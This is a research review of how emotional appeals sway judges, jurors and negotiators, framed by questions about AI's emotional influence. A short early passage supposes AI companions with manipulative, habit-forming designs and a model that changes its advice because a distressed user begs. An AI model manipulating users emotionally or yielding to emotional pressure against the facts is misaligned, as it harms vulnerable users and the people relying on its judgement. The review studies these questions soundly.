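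Finally, emotional influence can also be good for people. De Freitas and his colleagues found in earlier work that companion chatbots made people feel less lonely. Kirk and colleagues accept that AI companions can provide emotional support, and they think a well-designed system could help people become more like who they want to be. A fair comparison between AI and human influence has to count these benefits.

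### Four questions that divide the views

Part of this disagreement is about values: for example, whether a comforting attachment to a machine is bad for the person who has it. Most of the rest depends on four questions that researchers can investigate.

| Question | What the worried view predicts | What the sceptical view predicts |
|---|---|---|
| How strongly does emotion move human deciders? | Emotional appeals change real decisions, even those of trained professionals. | The effects are small or unreliable, and they shrink when the stakes are real. |
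| Can people resist? | Warnings give little protection, and neither does knowing that the display comes from a machine. | People discount an appeal once they recognise it, and they get better with practice. |
| Is emotion what makes AI persuasive or habit-forming? | Emotional content adds to the effect of the facts and keeps people using products that they would otherwise leave. | Information explains most of the persuasion, and usefulness or enjoyment explains most of the use. |
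| Do emotional appeals sway AI models? | Distress or anger changes a model's output when the facts stay the same. | Models apply the relevant rule whatever the emotional tone. |

People who worry about AI's emotional influence can argue that even a small effect on human decisions matters, because AI could multiply it across many conversations. They still have to show that the effect is real, since failed replications of the identifiable victim effect show that a famous result can shrink to nothing. Sceptics cannot rely on a small average effect alone, because an appeal might leave most people unmoved and still seriously harm a few who are lonely or in crisis.

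Whether people can resist affects which policies would work. According to Karpas, lawmakers in nearly every American state have introduced bills on chatbot safety in the last two years, and most rely on transparency, such as regular reminders that the user is talking to a chatbot. These reminders could help if sceptics are right that people discount emotion from machines. But if Luria is right that users already know they are talking to a chatbot and respond anyway, lawmakers would have to restrict the manipulative designs themselves.

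AI may be persuasive for one reason and habit-forming for another. A voter might change their mind because a chatbot supplied new facts, while a companion app's user might return every night out of affection or guilt. To find out how much emotion contributes to persuasion, researchers need to keep the facts the same and change only the emotional content. Habits are harder to test because they take weeks to form and people may return to a chatbot simply because they like it.

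For models, too, a fair test changes the emotion and keeps the facts the same. An appeal has swayed the model if its decision or advice moves in the direction the appeal pushes; a gentler tone towards a distressed user is not enough to show this. The results may also depend on the task, so Posner and Saran's findings do not contradict those of Shin and colleagues. A model might ignore sympathetic details in a court file and still approve of a plan because an upset user begs it to.

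A model that no emotional appeal could sway would still sometimes decide badly. If it ignored testimony like the grandmother's in *Payne* for being emotional, it would also ignore evidence of harm.

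## What emotion does to judges and jurors

Courts are a good place to study how strongly emotion moves people, because the law often limits which facts a decision may depend on. If judges rule differently when only an irrelevant fact about a litigant changes, something other than the law has influenced them. Wistrich and colleagues used this idea in six experiments with about 1,800 judges, most of them American. The researchers spoke at eighteen training events for judges between 2008 and 2013, and before each talk the judges ruled anonymously on a few short imaginary cases. Each case had at least two versions, which were assigned at random, and no judge knew that other versions existed.

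### Sympathy for a litigant

In one experiment, judges ruled on a medical marijuana case under an imaginary law. They included 68 judges from New York City's criminal court, 37 Canadian judges who specialised in criminal trials and 33 Canadian judges who did not. In the case, police had stopped a driver and found marijuana. The law protected patients who held a registration card. It also gave patients without a card a defence if a doctor "has stated" under oath that marijuana was likely to help with a serious condition. The driver had no card and got his doctor's statement only after his arrest. The judges had to decide whether a statement made that late still counted. If it did, they should dismiss the charge; if not, he would almost certainly be convicted.

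Two versions of a case raised the same legal question but described different drivers. In one, the driver was nineteen, unemployed and on probation for beating his ex-girlfriend. He had a juvenile record for drug dealing and suffered from occasional mild seizures that might stop within a year. In the other, he was a 55-year-old accountant with a wife, three children and no criminal record, and he was in severe pain from bone cancer that would probably kill him within a year. 54% of judges dismissed the charge against the teenager, and 84% dismissed it against the accountant.

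| Judges | Dismissed the charge against the 19-year-old | Dismissed the charge against the 55-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| New York criminal court | 38% (13 of 34) | 81% (26 of 32) |
| Canadian non-specialists | 65% (11 of 17) | 100% (15 of 15) |
| Canadian criminal specialists | 74% (14 of 19) | 76% (13 of 17) |
| All | 54% (38 of 70) | 84% (54 of 64) |

The Canadian specialists treated the two men almost identically. The New York judges also specialised in criminal cases but had a gap of 43 percentage points, so the Canadian result is not good evidence that practice with such cases protects judges from sympathy. Years on the bench made no detectable difference either. Only 36 Canadian specialists gave a ruling, so the difference between their two percentages has a margin of error of nearly 30 points either way. They may have been unusually disciplined, or the result may be luck.

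A judge could have defended either ruling in ordinary legal terms. The law did not specify when the doctor had to make the statement, which helps the driver, but the legislature probably did not want people to look for a helpful doctor after the police had caught them. Wistrich and colleagues suspect that sympathy affected which of these arguments seemed stronger. Psychologists use the term *motivated reasoning* for cases where people who want to reach a conclusion find good reasons for it and sincerely believe those reasons persuaded them. The researchers did not ask the judges for their reasons, so this experiment cannot confirm the suspicion.

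In another experiment, 231 Minnesota judges decided whether a city could strip-search everyone who entered the general population of its jail. An officer had forcibly searched the plaintiff in a hallway, and the plaintiff had then spent two hours naked in a cold room. Some judges read that the plaintiff was a man with a violent record who had attacked a liquor-store clerk with a razor blade, while others read that the plaintiff was a nineteen-year-old student arrested for trespassing while protesting higher tuition fees. Because the plaintiffs challenged the whole policy, the ruling would apply to every future arrestee, whoever had brought the case. Yet 84% of judges ruled for the student and only 50% for the robber.

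The researchers told some judges that the plaintiff was suing on behalf of a class of arrestees. Support for the student then fell to 65%, while support for the robber stayed at 51%. Wistrich and colleagues think that the mention of a class led judges to imagine other arrestees, who they pictured as more like the robber than the student. The result suggests that a simple reminder of everyone else could help with a problem that worries Frederick Schauer, which is that judges pay too much attention to the person in front of them. But the evidence is weak, because the gap between the student and the robber would change this much by chance about 7% of the time even if the reminder did nothing.

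An earlier version of this experiment had the opposite result. The researchers asked 60 Ohio appellate judges to review a lower court's decision against the city, and the sympathetic plaintiff was a Catholic nun arrested at an antiwar protest. Of the judges who answered, 48% upheld the decision when it favoured the nun and 63% when it favoured a robber. With only 53 answers, chance could easily explain the difference. The researchers suspected that the antiwar protest had put some judges off the nun. They may be right, but they proposed this explanation after seeing the result. The experiment also shows how hard it can be to predict whom a judge will find sympathetic.

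### Are the irrelevant facts really irrelevant?

In the bankruptcy experiment, 201 judges, more than half of all the bankruptcy judges in the United States, decided whether to cancel a credit card debt of $3,276. The debtor had never earned more than the minimum wage, and had lost a new job by going to Florida against the employer's warning. American law does not let bankruptcy cancel debts run up by fraud, and the bank argued that this debtor had never expected to repay. Among judges told that the trip was a spring break holiday with rounds of drinks for friends, 32% cancelled the debt, compared with 52% of those told that the debtor had gone to look after a mother with cancer and buy her medicine. Bankruptcy judges make such decisions all the time, so unfamiliarity with the law is unlikely to explain the gap. The debtor's sex, which the researchers also varied, made no significant difference.

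A critic could reply that the reason for the trip was evidence of what the debtor intended, which was the central question in the case. Somebody who spends borrowed money on a sick mother may be more responsible, and so more likely to have meant to pay it back. If the judges reasoned this way, they were assessing the debtor's honesty, and sympathy need not have played any part. Wistrich and colleagues accept that this is possible but think none of their other cases has the same problem.

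The marijuana case may have a milder version of this problem. Seizures are easier to fake than terminal cancer, so a judge who read about the teenager had more reason to think about people abusing the law. The researchers answer that the law must treat statements made after an arrest the same way for every patient. They are right that the judges' answers should not have differed. But each judge could have generalised about fraud from a single patient, which is a reasoning mistake that doesn't require any feeling towards him.

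The pollution experiment has the same problem. Judges in three states set punitive damages against a man who had secretly dumped toxic chemicals in a lake. The median award was $1 million if he came from the judge's own state and $1.5 million if he came from another. The difference could reflect a dislike of outsiders, but Maroney points out that it could also reflect unemotional calculation, since some judges owe their jobs to local people. She therefore sets aside both this experiment and the bankruptcy one when she assesses the evidence.

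The forged visa experiment is harder to explain away. Of the judges who read about a father with a critically ill daughter, 44% ruled that he had forged an identification card. When the man instead worked for a drug cartel and had come to track down a thief, 60% did. Newly appointed and experienced judges were equally affected. The federal judges also chose a sentence, and they gave the cartel's man more time in prison, as the law allows. They could have expressed all their sympathy for the father through a shorter sentence, but that sympathy also affected how they read the law.

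In the remaining experiment, a janitor at a ferry terminal had failed a random drug test, and a search of his locker had turned up drugs. The judges had to decide whether his job was dangerous enough to others to justify random testing, a question that does not depend on what the search found. When the locker contained a marijuana joint, 44% of judges admitted the evidence, compared with 55% when it contained heroin, a difference that could be due to chance. The difference was larger (42% and 56%) in a version with more heroin and a list of contacts at a local high school, but the researchers wrote that version after a milder one had produced no effect.

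The experiments provide good evidence that judges' feelings about a litigant can change their answer to a legal question. They are weaker evidence of how often this happens, because the researchers chose questions on which the law was unclear and litigants who were almost caricatures. Even then, the gap in the visa case was 16 points, so most judges would probably have ruled the same way for both men. The judges also had only two options, whereas in a real court a judge who pitied the dying man could convict him and suspend the sentence. Wistrich and colleagues conclude that sympathy affects how judges use the discretion that unclear law leaves them, and they found no sign that judges defy clear law.

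### Longer cases

Another possible weakness is that a judge who reads one page at a conference has little to go on except a first impression. In *Justice is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, Than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) tested federal judges under more realistic conditions. Each judge had 55 minutes to decide an appeal adapted from a real war crimes case, with legal briefs from both sides. The researchers varied a weak precedent and some legally irrelevant characteristics of the defendant. Law professors who were asked to predict the result expected the precedent to matter more.

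The professors were wrong. The rate at which judges upheld the lower court's decision differed by 45 percentage points between the two defendants, while the precedent had no detectable effect. In their written reasons, the judges discussed the precedent and policy, but none mentioned the defendant's characteristics. This is consistent with motivated reasoning, and it means that judges' opinions are a poor guide to whether sympathy influenced them.

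The experiment was small, with 31 judges by the researchers' later count, so about fifteen or sixteen decided each defendant's case. If two of them had voted differently, the rate for that defendant would have moved by about 13 points. The true gap could therefore be well below 45 points, and a modest effect of precedent could have gone unnoticed.

*Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2023) reports that when 91 students at elite American law schools decided the same appeal, their decisions depended on the precedent and not on sympathy, the reverse of the result for judges. GPT-4o resembled the students when Posner and Saran gave it this appeal. Perhaps students follow precedent because their teachers reward them for it, while judges have learned how much discretion a weak precedent leaves them. Legal training alone does not make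 people decide by sympathy, and we may learn little about judges from experiments on students.

A later experiment with more judges found no evidence that legally irrelevant sympathies affected their decisions, and at best weak evidence that the law did. Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide a case about a car accident. They had registered the experiment in advance, which makes it harder to pick out whichever analysis gives a striking result. An experiment of this size could still miss a small effect. But its result does not fit the idea that judges generally decide by sympathy once they have time to think, and it is a reason not to treat the 45-point gap in the war crimes appeal as typical.

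### Angry and sad victims

The emotional appeals in these experiments came from facts about a litigant, but victim impact statements bring grieving people's emotion directly into the courtroom. Since *Payne v. Tennessee* allowed them in death penalty cases, psychologists have studied whether the statements make jurors harsher.

Nuñez, Myers and colleagues (2017), in *The Impact of Angry Versus Sad Victim Impact Statements*, showed 581 people a video of the sentencing phase of a murder trial. All of them were willing to consider a death sentence, as jurors in American capital cases must be. Different versions of the video included an angry victim impact statement, a sad one or none, and the defence offered either strong or weak reasons for mercy. The angry statement increased the number of death sentences, but the sad one did not. Participants who became angry during the trial were also more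 likely to choose death, while those who became sad were not.

This is roughly what appraisal theories, which link anger to blame, would predict. People who saw the angry statement also gave less weight to the reasons for mercy, as earlier work on angry jurors would suggest. The link between participants' own anger and their sentences is weaker evidence, because people who already want to execute the defendant may become angrier while watching. The comparison between statements avoids this problem because the researchers chose which statement each participant saw. But the two statements differed in both wording and demeanour (Myers, Nuñez and colleagues, 2018, *The Heterogeneity of Victim Impact Statements*), so it is hard to know whether jurors reacted to what the witness said or how they said it.

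A sad witness can make a listener angry at the person who caused the sadness, so testimony like the grandmother's in *Payne* could still harm a defendant, even if it is less dangerous than critics feared. In an earlier experiment by Raymond Paternoster and Jerome Deise, which Myers and colleagues describe, 62.5% of participants who saw a victim impact statement voted for death, compared with 17.5% of those who did not. The comparison did not include an especially angry statement. Still, those who saw the statement felt angrier and more vengeful, which accounted for some of the difference, as did sympathy for the victim's family.

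Most experiments have not found anything like this. *Victim impact statements limit the effects of perspective taking on juror decisions* (Skorinko, Laurent and colleagues, 2024) summarises a 2021 meta-analysis by Maarten Kunst and colleagues of 36 studies of victim impact statements. Of 24 experiments on the death penalty, seven found that statements led to more death sentences and 17 found no effect. Of seven experiments on other sentences, five found that statements made them harsher. None of the five studies of real case files found an association between statements and sentences. Kunst and colleagues concluded that there was too little evidence to say what effect the statements generally have.

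Seventeen null results would not show that the effect is zero, because a small experiment can miss a real effect. But they do rule out the idea that a grieving relative's statement will reliably bring about a death sentence. *The Effects of Impact Statements on Jurors' Decisions* (West, Boppre and colleagues, 2019) compared victim impact statements with statements about how the defendant's execution would affect the people close to him. Neither kind strongly influenced mock jurors. The strength of the evidence for and against a death sentence mattered much more.

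The results may vary so much partly because the statements do. In the mild version used in one experiment by Skorinko and colleagues, a murdered man's fiancée said only that they had been planning to marry, while his father said he was devastated and struggling to keep up at work. In the severe version, she said the murder had destroyed her future, and he described what it had done to his and his wife's jobs and mental health. Across four experiments with 881 people, severe statements usually made the defendant look worse, and in the last experiment they led to more death sentences. But severe statements contain more information about the harm, which *Payne* allows jurors to consider. To find out what emotion adds, researchers would have to describe the same losses with more and less feeling.

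Angry statements may also be unusual in real trials. Myers and colleagues analysed transcripts of 192 statements from real death penalty trials and found more sadness than anger. Only about a third mentioned the defendant at all, and very few of those asked for vengeance or a particular punishment. Most of the 192 statements described the victim, the family's shock at the news and what the victim had meant to them. The language was no more emotional than that of newspapers and novels. But transcripts leave out tears, photographs and music, and some statements are overwhelming. At the trial of Timothy McVeigh, who bombed a federal building in Oklahoma City, the judge and jurors wept as a mother described learning that rescuers had recovered only her two-year-old daughter's hand.

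Experiments also support Justice Powell's other worry in *Booth*, that jurors would value some victims more than others. In one experiment that Myers and colleagues cite, mock jurors were more likely to choose a death sentence if the victim had a higher social status. A victim impact statement can have this effect without making anyone noticeably emotional, and a rule against angry language would not prevent it.

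### Photographs

Photographs of a body are often relevant to a trial because they can show how somebody died, though they usually show much less about who was responsible. American judges can exclude such evidence if its power to prejudice jurors substantially outweighs what it proves. To apply this rule well, they need some idea of how much a gruesome picture affects people.

In *Gruesome Evidence and Emotion* (2006), David Bright and Jane Goodman-Delahunty gave mock jurors a murder case with gruesome photographs, neutral photographs or none. People who saw gruesome photographs were angrier at the defendant than those who saw none, and this anger helped explain why they thought the prosecution's evidence was stronger. Both gruesome and neutral photographs raised the conviction rate, so some of the effect may come from having a picture at all, perhaps because it makes the prosecution's account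 easier to imagine. Gruesome verbal descriptions did not have the same effect.

Jessica Salerno tested a possible remedy in *Seeing Red* (2017). Gruesome photographs in colour disgusted mock jurors and led to more convictions, while the same photographs in black and white did not. If this holds up, courts could show such photographs in black and white and lose little information about the injuries. However, an earlier experiment by Kevin Douglas and colleagues (1997) found that photographs of a murder victim led to more convictions both in colour and in black and white. The jurors in that experiment also believed they had judged the case fairly, so judges may not learn much by asking jurors whether a picture has swayed them.

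Even pictures that are not gruesome can worry a court. In the Canadian case *Berner*, an appeal court held that the sentencing judge erred by looking at a photograph of a child who had died and a video of her performing at school, according to Department of Justice Canada's *Impact Statements at Sentencing*. The court thought that such material heightened emotions, risked an unjust sentence and led the family to expect that their tribute would affect the length of the sentence. This last concern is for the family, who may feel that their loss did not matter if a court invites them to express their grief and then has to disregard it.

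### Remorse

Defendants can make emotional appeals too, most commonly by showing remorse. Unlike the father's sick daughter in the visa case, remorse is often legally relevant, because someone who regrets a crime may deserve less punishment or be less likely to commit another. It is also easy to claim, and defendants have an obvious reason to do so.

A defendant's apparent remorse seems to matter a great deal to jurors in death penalty cases. *But Was He Sorry?* (1998), by Theodore Eisenberg, Stephen Garvey and Martin Wells, used interviews with people who had served on such juries in South Carolina. Jurors who believed the defendant was sorry were more likely to have voted for life imprisonment, though this made little difference when they thought the crime was extremely vicious. The interviews took place after the trials, so some jurors who had voted for death may have come to remember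 the defendant as colder than he had seemed in court. Jurors may also be unable to tell whether a defendant is really sorry.

Judges seem much less moved by apologies. Rachlinski, Guthrie and Wistrich tested this in *Contrition in the Courtroom* (2013), another series of experiments with sitting judges. An apology made judges slightly more lenient in some criminal cases, but it made little difference overall. A juror in a murder trial may hear only one apology, but a judge hears them every week from people who want a shorter sentence, and so has good reason to treat them as weak evidence. As with the relief fund official, this skepticism hurts honest people, here the defendants who mean their apologies.

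Judges gave little weight to a defendant's apology, which openly asks for mercy, but in the marijuana experiment the description of a dying man changed their reading of a statute. Perhaps judges resist an emotional appeal better when they can see that somebody is making one. The experiments differed in many other ways, though, and nobody designed them to test this idea.

### From imaginary cases to real sentences

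People who decide imaginary cases know that nobody will go to prison, which could make them careless and so more open to emotion. But their emotions could also be weaker, because reading about a dying man is less moving than seeing one. Wistrich and colleagues cite research in which people who watched parts of a trial on video reacted more emotionally than people who read a transcript. The effect of emotion in mock cases could therefore be larger or smaller than in real ones, and the only way to find out is to look at real decisions.

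The largest such study of victim impact statements comes from Canada. Dufour (2021), in *The Impact of Victim Impact Statements*, examined 1,332 sentencing rulings and found that overall, statements did not contribute to longer prison terms. Victims were more likely to submit one when the crime was severe, and severe crimes also lead to longer sentences, so a simple comparison could make statements look influential even if judges ignored them. In a Law360 Canada article, *Victim impact statements, sentencing*, the researchers report that the rulings dated from 2016 to 2018 and that they found no evidence of an effect once they took severity into account.

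However, the published version of the study, by Skorinko and colleagues, also reports that sentences were longer when victims read their statements aloud and when there were more statements. Hearing a victim speak may affect a judge more than reading the same words. But victims of worse crimes may be more determined to speak, and a crime with several victims produces more statements and deserves a longer sentence. Without random assignment, it is hard to tell these explanations apart.

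The Canadian results also cannot show what a jury would have done. Canadian judges choose the sentence and can compare it with other cases. American jurors in a death penalty case usually have no other cases to compare, and they choose between two punishments instead of adjusting a number of years. Judges may also react differently from jurors to the same emotion. Skorinko and colleagues cite interviews in which judges considered anger less acceptable in a victim impact statement than other emotions, so an angry victim who impresses a jury might irritate a judge.

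Victim impact statements are also rarer than the attention to them suggests. Department of Justice Canada reports that courts in five provinces and territories recorded a statement in about 8% of the cases that ended in a finding of guilt in 2022/2023. If the statements affect sentences, they do so in a small and unusual group of cases, so the average sentence across all cases would hardly change.

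Some evidence from real cases agrees with the experiments on judges' sympathies. Wistrich and colleagues cite a study of court records which concluded that judges consider how bad a crime was when they decide whether to exclude evidence from an improper search, as they did in the janitor's case. *Judging the Judiciary by the Numbers* (Rachlinski and Wistrich, 2017) describes a study of federal judges. In cases about gender, such as sexual harassment, judges with at least one daughter were 7% more likely to vote for a female plaintiff than judges with no daughters. In other cases, having a daughter made no difference. Empathy is a natural explanation, but judges with daughters may simply have learned more about how employers treat women.

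Rachlinski and Wistrich, two of the researchers behind the marijuana experiment, admit that no study provides a usable estimate of how many real cases such influences distort. They also think research on judges probably focuses too much on their failings, because scholars set out to find bias.

A rough calculation shows why the experiments and the court records may both be right. In 1924, the judge Benjamin Cardozo guessed that at least nine-tenths of cases have only one possible outcome. If he was right, and if replacing an unpleasant litigant with a pleasant one changes 20% of the rulings in the other tenth, it changes only 2% of all rulings. A study of court records could easily miss an effect that small, particularly since most litigants are neither very pleasant nor very unpleasant. But many precedents are set in close cases, so a small share of rulings could still greatly influence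 the law.

### What deliberation changes

In most experiments, mock jurors decide alone, but real jurors have to discuss the case and usually have to agree. Discussion might cancel out individual emotions, because a juror swayed by a photograph has to give the others a reason, and somebody may remind the group what the photograph does not prove.

Discussion does not always correct a bias, partly because juries usually reach the verdict that most of their members favoured at the start. In *The American Jury* (1966), Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel found that this happened in about nine out of ten juries that had a majority on the first ballot. In a close case, this can magnify a small bias. Suppose that each of twelve jurors independently has a 50% chance of favouring conviction at the start. The chance that at least seven of them do is about 39%. If an upsetting photograph raises each juror's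 chance to 60%, the chance of a majority for conviction rises by about 28 points, to 67%.

By the same calculation, a similar bias in individual jurors rarely produces an initial majority for conviction when the evidence clearly favours the defendant. If each juror's chance of favouring conviction rises from 20% to 30%, the chance of such a majority rises from 0.4% to only about 4%. The calculation assumes that jurors form their first opinions independently, which is not quite true, because they all saw the same photograph. But the result is consistent with *Bias in Judgment* (1996), a review by Norbert Kerr, Robert MacCoun and Geoffrey Kramer, which found that groups are sometimes more biased than their members and sometimes less, depending partly on how close the case is.

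The rule for reaching a verdict matters too. In most American states with the death penalty, all twelve jurors have to vote for death, so one juror's sympathy for the defendant can be enough to save his life, even if an angry victim impact statement has persuaded the other eleven. This may be one reason the other jurors in the case Bandes describes put so much pressure on the one who felt sorry for the defendant.

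Group discussion can also make emotional judgements more extreme. For *Deliberating About Dollars* (2000), David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Daniel Kahneman had about 3,000 people decide how to punish companies that had injured someone, first alone and then in groups of six. Groups whose members initially favoured severe punishment became more severe, and groups that initially favoured mild punishment became milder. Dollar awards generally went up. The researchers connect these awards with outrage, and discussion among outraged people gives each of them more reasons to be outraged.

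Jurors' discussion of the facts may also hide the influence of emotion. Kalven and Zeisel asked trial judges how they would have decided the cases that juries decided in their courtrooms. According to Wistrich and colleagues, Kalven and Zeisel traced roughly 20% of the disagreements between judge and jury in criminal cases to the jury's sympathies. They thought that jurors rarely defy the law on purpose. When the evidence leaves some doubt, jurors who feel for the defendant look harder for that doubt and find it, much as judges seem to do with an unclear statute. These jurors can discuss only the evidence and still reach a verdict that depends on sympathy.

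Finally, jurors are exposed to each other's emotions during deliberation. In *One Angry Woman* (2015), Jessica Salerno and Liana Peter-Hagene had people discuss a murder case by computer with what they believed were five other jurors. Four agreed with the participant and one held out. Participants became less confident in their own verdict when the holdout had a man's name and expressed anger, but more confident when the holdout had a woman's name and made the same arguments with the same anger. The participants could not see or hear anyone and did not have to reach a unanimous verdict, so the effect could differ in a real jury room.

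## Anger, tears and disappointment in negotiations and at work

Negotiators decide how much of their own money to give up, whereas judges and jurors usually have nothing of their own at stake. Misreading an angry or disappointed counterpart can therefore be expensive. Negotiators also have good reason to pay attention to these emotions, which may show how close the other side is to walking away.

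### Why anger can win concessions

Three experiments by Gerben van Kleef, Carsten De Dreu and Antony Manstead, published as *The interpersonal effects of anger and happiness in negotiations* (2004), prompted much of the research on this subject. Van Kleef's doctoral thesis, *Emotion in social conflict* (2004), sets out two competing predictions, which match the two paths of the EASI model. A negotiator facing an angry opponent might become angry and stubborn, or might infer that the opponent has a tough limit and make concessions.

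In the first experiment, 128 students at the University of Amsterdam tried to sell mobile phones by computer to a buyer that was really a program making everyone the same offers. They bargained over the price, the warranty and the service contract. A chart showed them how many points each outcome was worth to them, up to 760 in total. More points meant more tickets in a lottery for about $40, but only students who reached an agreement could enter.

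After every other round, the students read a message that supposedly revealed the buyer's next offer. For some students, the message began with a line such as "This offer makes me really angry". Others read that the buyer was happy, and a control group saw only the next offer. The researchers told students that the buyer did not know anyone would read these messages, so that the students would take the emotions as genuine.

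Between the first and sixth rounds, students lowered their demands by an average of 210 points for the angry buyer, 173 for the unemotional buyer and 122 for the happy one. The happy buyer got less than the unemotional one because a seller has little reason to improve an offer that already pleases the buyer. Students conceded the most to the angry buyer even though they became angrier themselves and formed a worse impression of that buyer.

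The next experiment, with 103 students, tested whether students were using the buyer's anger to work out how far the buyer would go. If they were, the anger should matter most when the buyer's offers barely improved and the deal looked in danger, so the researchers also varied how quickly the buyer conceded.

| Buyer's own concessions | Points students conceded to an angry buyer | Points students conceded to a happy buyer |
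|---|---|---|
| Small | 240 | 73 |
| Moderate | 219 | 146 |
| Large | 208 | 166 |

The buyer's anger made a large difference to how much students conceded when the buyer conceded little. When the buyer conceded a lot, the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Students who faced a buyer making small concessions thought that an angry buyer had a tougher limit than a happy one (8.98 against 7.17 on a 15-point scale), and these estimates accounted for part of the effect of anger on concessions. But the students gave their estimates after bargaining, so some may have concluded that the buyer was tough because they had already conceded so much.

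These experiments are better evidence of how anger affects people's demands than of how it affects their chances of reaching a deal. The researchers stopped the bargaining after six rounds and left out the few students who had agreed earlier, so they could not find out whether anger causes more negotiations to collapse. The students also could not start a quarrel, because the buyer's offers followed a fixed pattern whatever they did.

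In *The Positive and Negative Effects of Anger on Dispute Resolution* (2004), Ray Friedman and colleagues studied eBay buyers and sellers in online mediation. Anger made a settlement less likely, largely because it provoked anger in return. This effect was weaker when the other side was vulnerable because of a bad reputation. People with worse disputes may have been both angrier and less likely to settle, so anger may not have caused all of these failures. Still, a negotiator who knows only the laboratory results would probably underestimate the risk that anger will escalate a real dispute.

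Anger can also affect later negotiations. In the bargaining experiment by Van Kleef and De Dreu, students who negotiated again with a partner who had been angry demanded 32 points out of a possible 50, compared with 38 if the partner had shown no emotion. Students who moved on to a new partner demanded 36 whether their first partner had been angry or shown no emotion, so the earlier anger had not made them timid in general. However, the researchers assigned the partners. People who can choose may avoid an angry partner, and Van Kleef and De Dreu cite an experiment in which negotiators left angry parties out of a coalition.

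In a further experiment, Van Kleef and De Dreu found that apologising after an angry outburst improved the partner's impression of the angry person, but its effect on bargaining depended on who received the apology. Students who generally cared about fair outcomes became more cooperative, while those who mainly cared about their own outcomes became more competitive, perhaps because they saw the apology as weakness.

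### How large is the effect?

The original finding has held up better than the identifiable victim effect. In *A successful direct replication of Van Kleef* (2017), Pollmann, van Amelsvoort and colleagues repeated the comparison of angry and happy opponents and found almost the same pattern. They called the effect medium-sized and robust, but noted that some looser tests had found no effect or a different one. FORRT's online atlas lists only this replication in its entry *The Interpersonal Effects of Anger and Happiness in Negotiations*.

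*The Effects of Emotional Expressions in Negotiation* (Sharma, Elfenbein and colleagues, 2020) is a meta-analysis that combined the results of 64 published and unpublished studies from three decades. It found that expressing negative emotions generally led a negotiator's counterparts to concede more but also to trust the negotiator less.

In *The advantages and disadvantages of interpersonal anger*, Wang, He and colleagues (2023) studied anger specifically. Their analysis of how it affects concessions, for example, combined 23 comparisons between anger and no emotion, with 2,824 people in total. They measured effects with *Hedges' g*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of scores within the groups (the pooled standard deviation), with a slight correction for small samples. Dividing by the spread makes experiments that used different scales comparable.

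For example, the students in Van Kleef and De Dreu's experiment rated their impression of an angry partner at 3.92 on average and of an unemotional partner at 5.48. The standard deviations were 1.29 and 1.06, or about 1.18 when pooled, and the small-sample correction is about 0.99:

g = (3.92 − 5.48) ÷ 1.18 × 0.99 ≈ −1.31

The minus sign means that the angry partner made the worse impression. Researchers often call a g of about 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Here are some of the averages that Wang and colleagues calculated for anger compared with no emotion, after adjusting for studies that may have gone unpublished:

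| Outcome | g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Concessions to the angry person | 0.26 | 0.10 to 0.42 |
| Helpful or cooperative behaviour | −0.55 | −0.65 to −0.46 |
| Attitudes towards the angry person | −1.03 | −1.11 to −0.96 |
| Desire for revenge | 0.54 | 0.34 to 0.74 |

With a g of 0.26, a randomly chosen negotiator who faced an angry counterpart would concede more than one who faced an unemotional counterpart about 57% of the time, assuming scores follow a bell curve. If anger had no effect, the figure would be 50%. The effect was larger when researchers compared anger with happiness (g = 0.41), as the 2004 results would suggest.

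On average, angry negotiators gain a little and become much less popular. The damage to helpful behaviour is less certain than it appears in the table, because the estimate before adjustment was −0.34, with an interval that almost reached zero. Results also varied widely between experiments, so the average can be a poor guide to any one situation.

### When anger backfires

Anger works as a threat only if the other side needs the deal. A tenant who shouts at a landlord with ten other applicants will probably lose the flat. In Wang and colleagues' meta-analysis, anger greatly increased concessions from people with little power (g = 0.88) but not from people with a lot of power (−0.03). When the angry person had little power, anger reduced concessions (−0.65). Each of these figures comes from only two or three comparisons, so none is decisive.

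A related experiment has done badly in replications. In 2008, Eric van Dijk, van Kleef and two colleagues had people divide chips with a partner who could reject the offer. When proposers had little to lose from a rejection, they offered fewer chips to angry partners than to happy ones. *Many Labs 5* (Ebersole and colleagues, 2020) retested this study and nine others after earlier replications had failed. The original researchers had raised concerns about the design of those replications, so experts reviewed an improved design in advance, and several laboratories then ran both the earlier and improved versions.

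Skorb and colleagues (2020), in *Many Labs 5*, repeated the experiment on anger and found an average effect one ninth the size of the original. The effect was statistically significant only in the improved version of the experiment, and the difference between the versions could be due to chance. FORRT's *A social functional approach to emotions in bargaining* lists two failed replications and one mixed one. These results do not undermine the 2004 finding, because the evidence that nearly vanished was for anger backfiring. They do give reason to doubt the precise figures on power, though the underlying idea is plausible.

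The effect of anger also depends on what the dispute is about. People can split the difference on a price, but parents who disagree about whether to raise their child in a religion may feel that any compromise is a betrayal. Fieke Harinck and van Kleef compared conflicts over interests with conflicts over values in *Be Hard on the Interests and Soft on the Values* (2012). In their figures, which Wang and colleagues reproduce, people in a conflict over values gave higher unfairness ratings when the other side was angry (4.38, against 3.32 without anger). In a conflict over interests, anger made almost no difference (3.58 and 3.63). Anger over values also led to retaliation. Perhaps negotiators see it as a moral accusation, which doesn't help them judge how much more to offer.

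Expressing anger can also backfire when it is directed at a person rather than their offer. Steinel, Van Kleef and Harinck (2008) argued that earlier results conflicted because studies had mixed these two kinds of anger. When the anger was about the offer, people used it to estimate the opponent's limit and conceded more than they did to a happy opponent, but they conceded less when it was directed at them personally. "This price is outrageous" suggests that a better price would solve the problem, whereas "you are outrageous" suggests no solution and gives the listener a reason to retaliate.

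Culture may also matter, because people disagree about when anger is acceptable. Wang and colleagues found that anger increased concessions in studies from Western cultures (g = 0.33) but not in those from Eastern ones (−0.13), although the Eastern group had only four comparisons. Hajo Adam, Aiwa Shirako and William Maddux had found a similar contrast within the United States in *Cultural Variance in the Interpersonal Effects of Anger in Negotiations* (2010). European Americans conceded more to an angry opponent than to an unemotional one, while Asians and Asian Americans conceded less. The contrast seems to depend on norms, since Asian and Asian American participants conceded more to anger when the researchers described it as appropriate.

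### Disappointment and sadness

Disappointment is less threatening than anger. A disappointed negotiator shows that they expected better, which can win concessions by making the other side feel guilty. In *Supplication and Appeasement in Conflict and Negotiation* (2006), Van Kleef, De Dreu and Manstead found that participants conceded more to opponents who were disappointed or worried than to opponents who felt guilty or regretful. Participants liked the guilty opponents better but took advantage of them, presumably because somebody who feels guilty about claiming too much can give some of it back.

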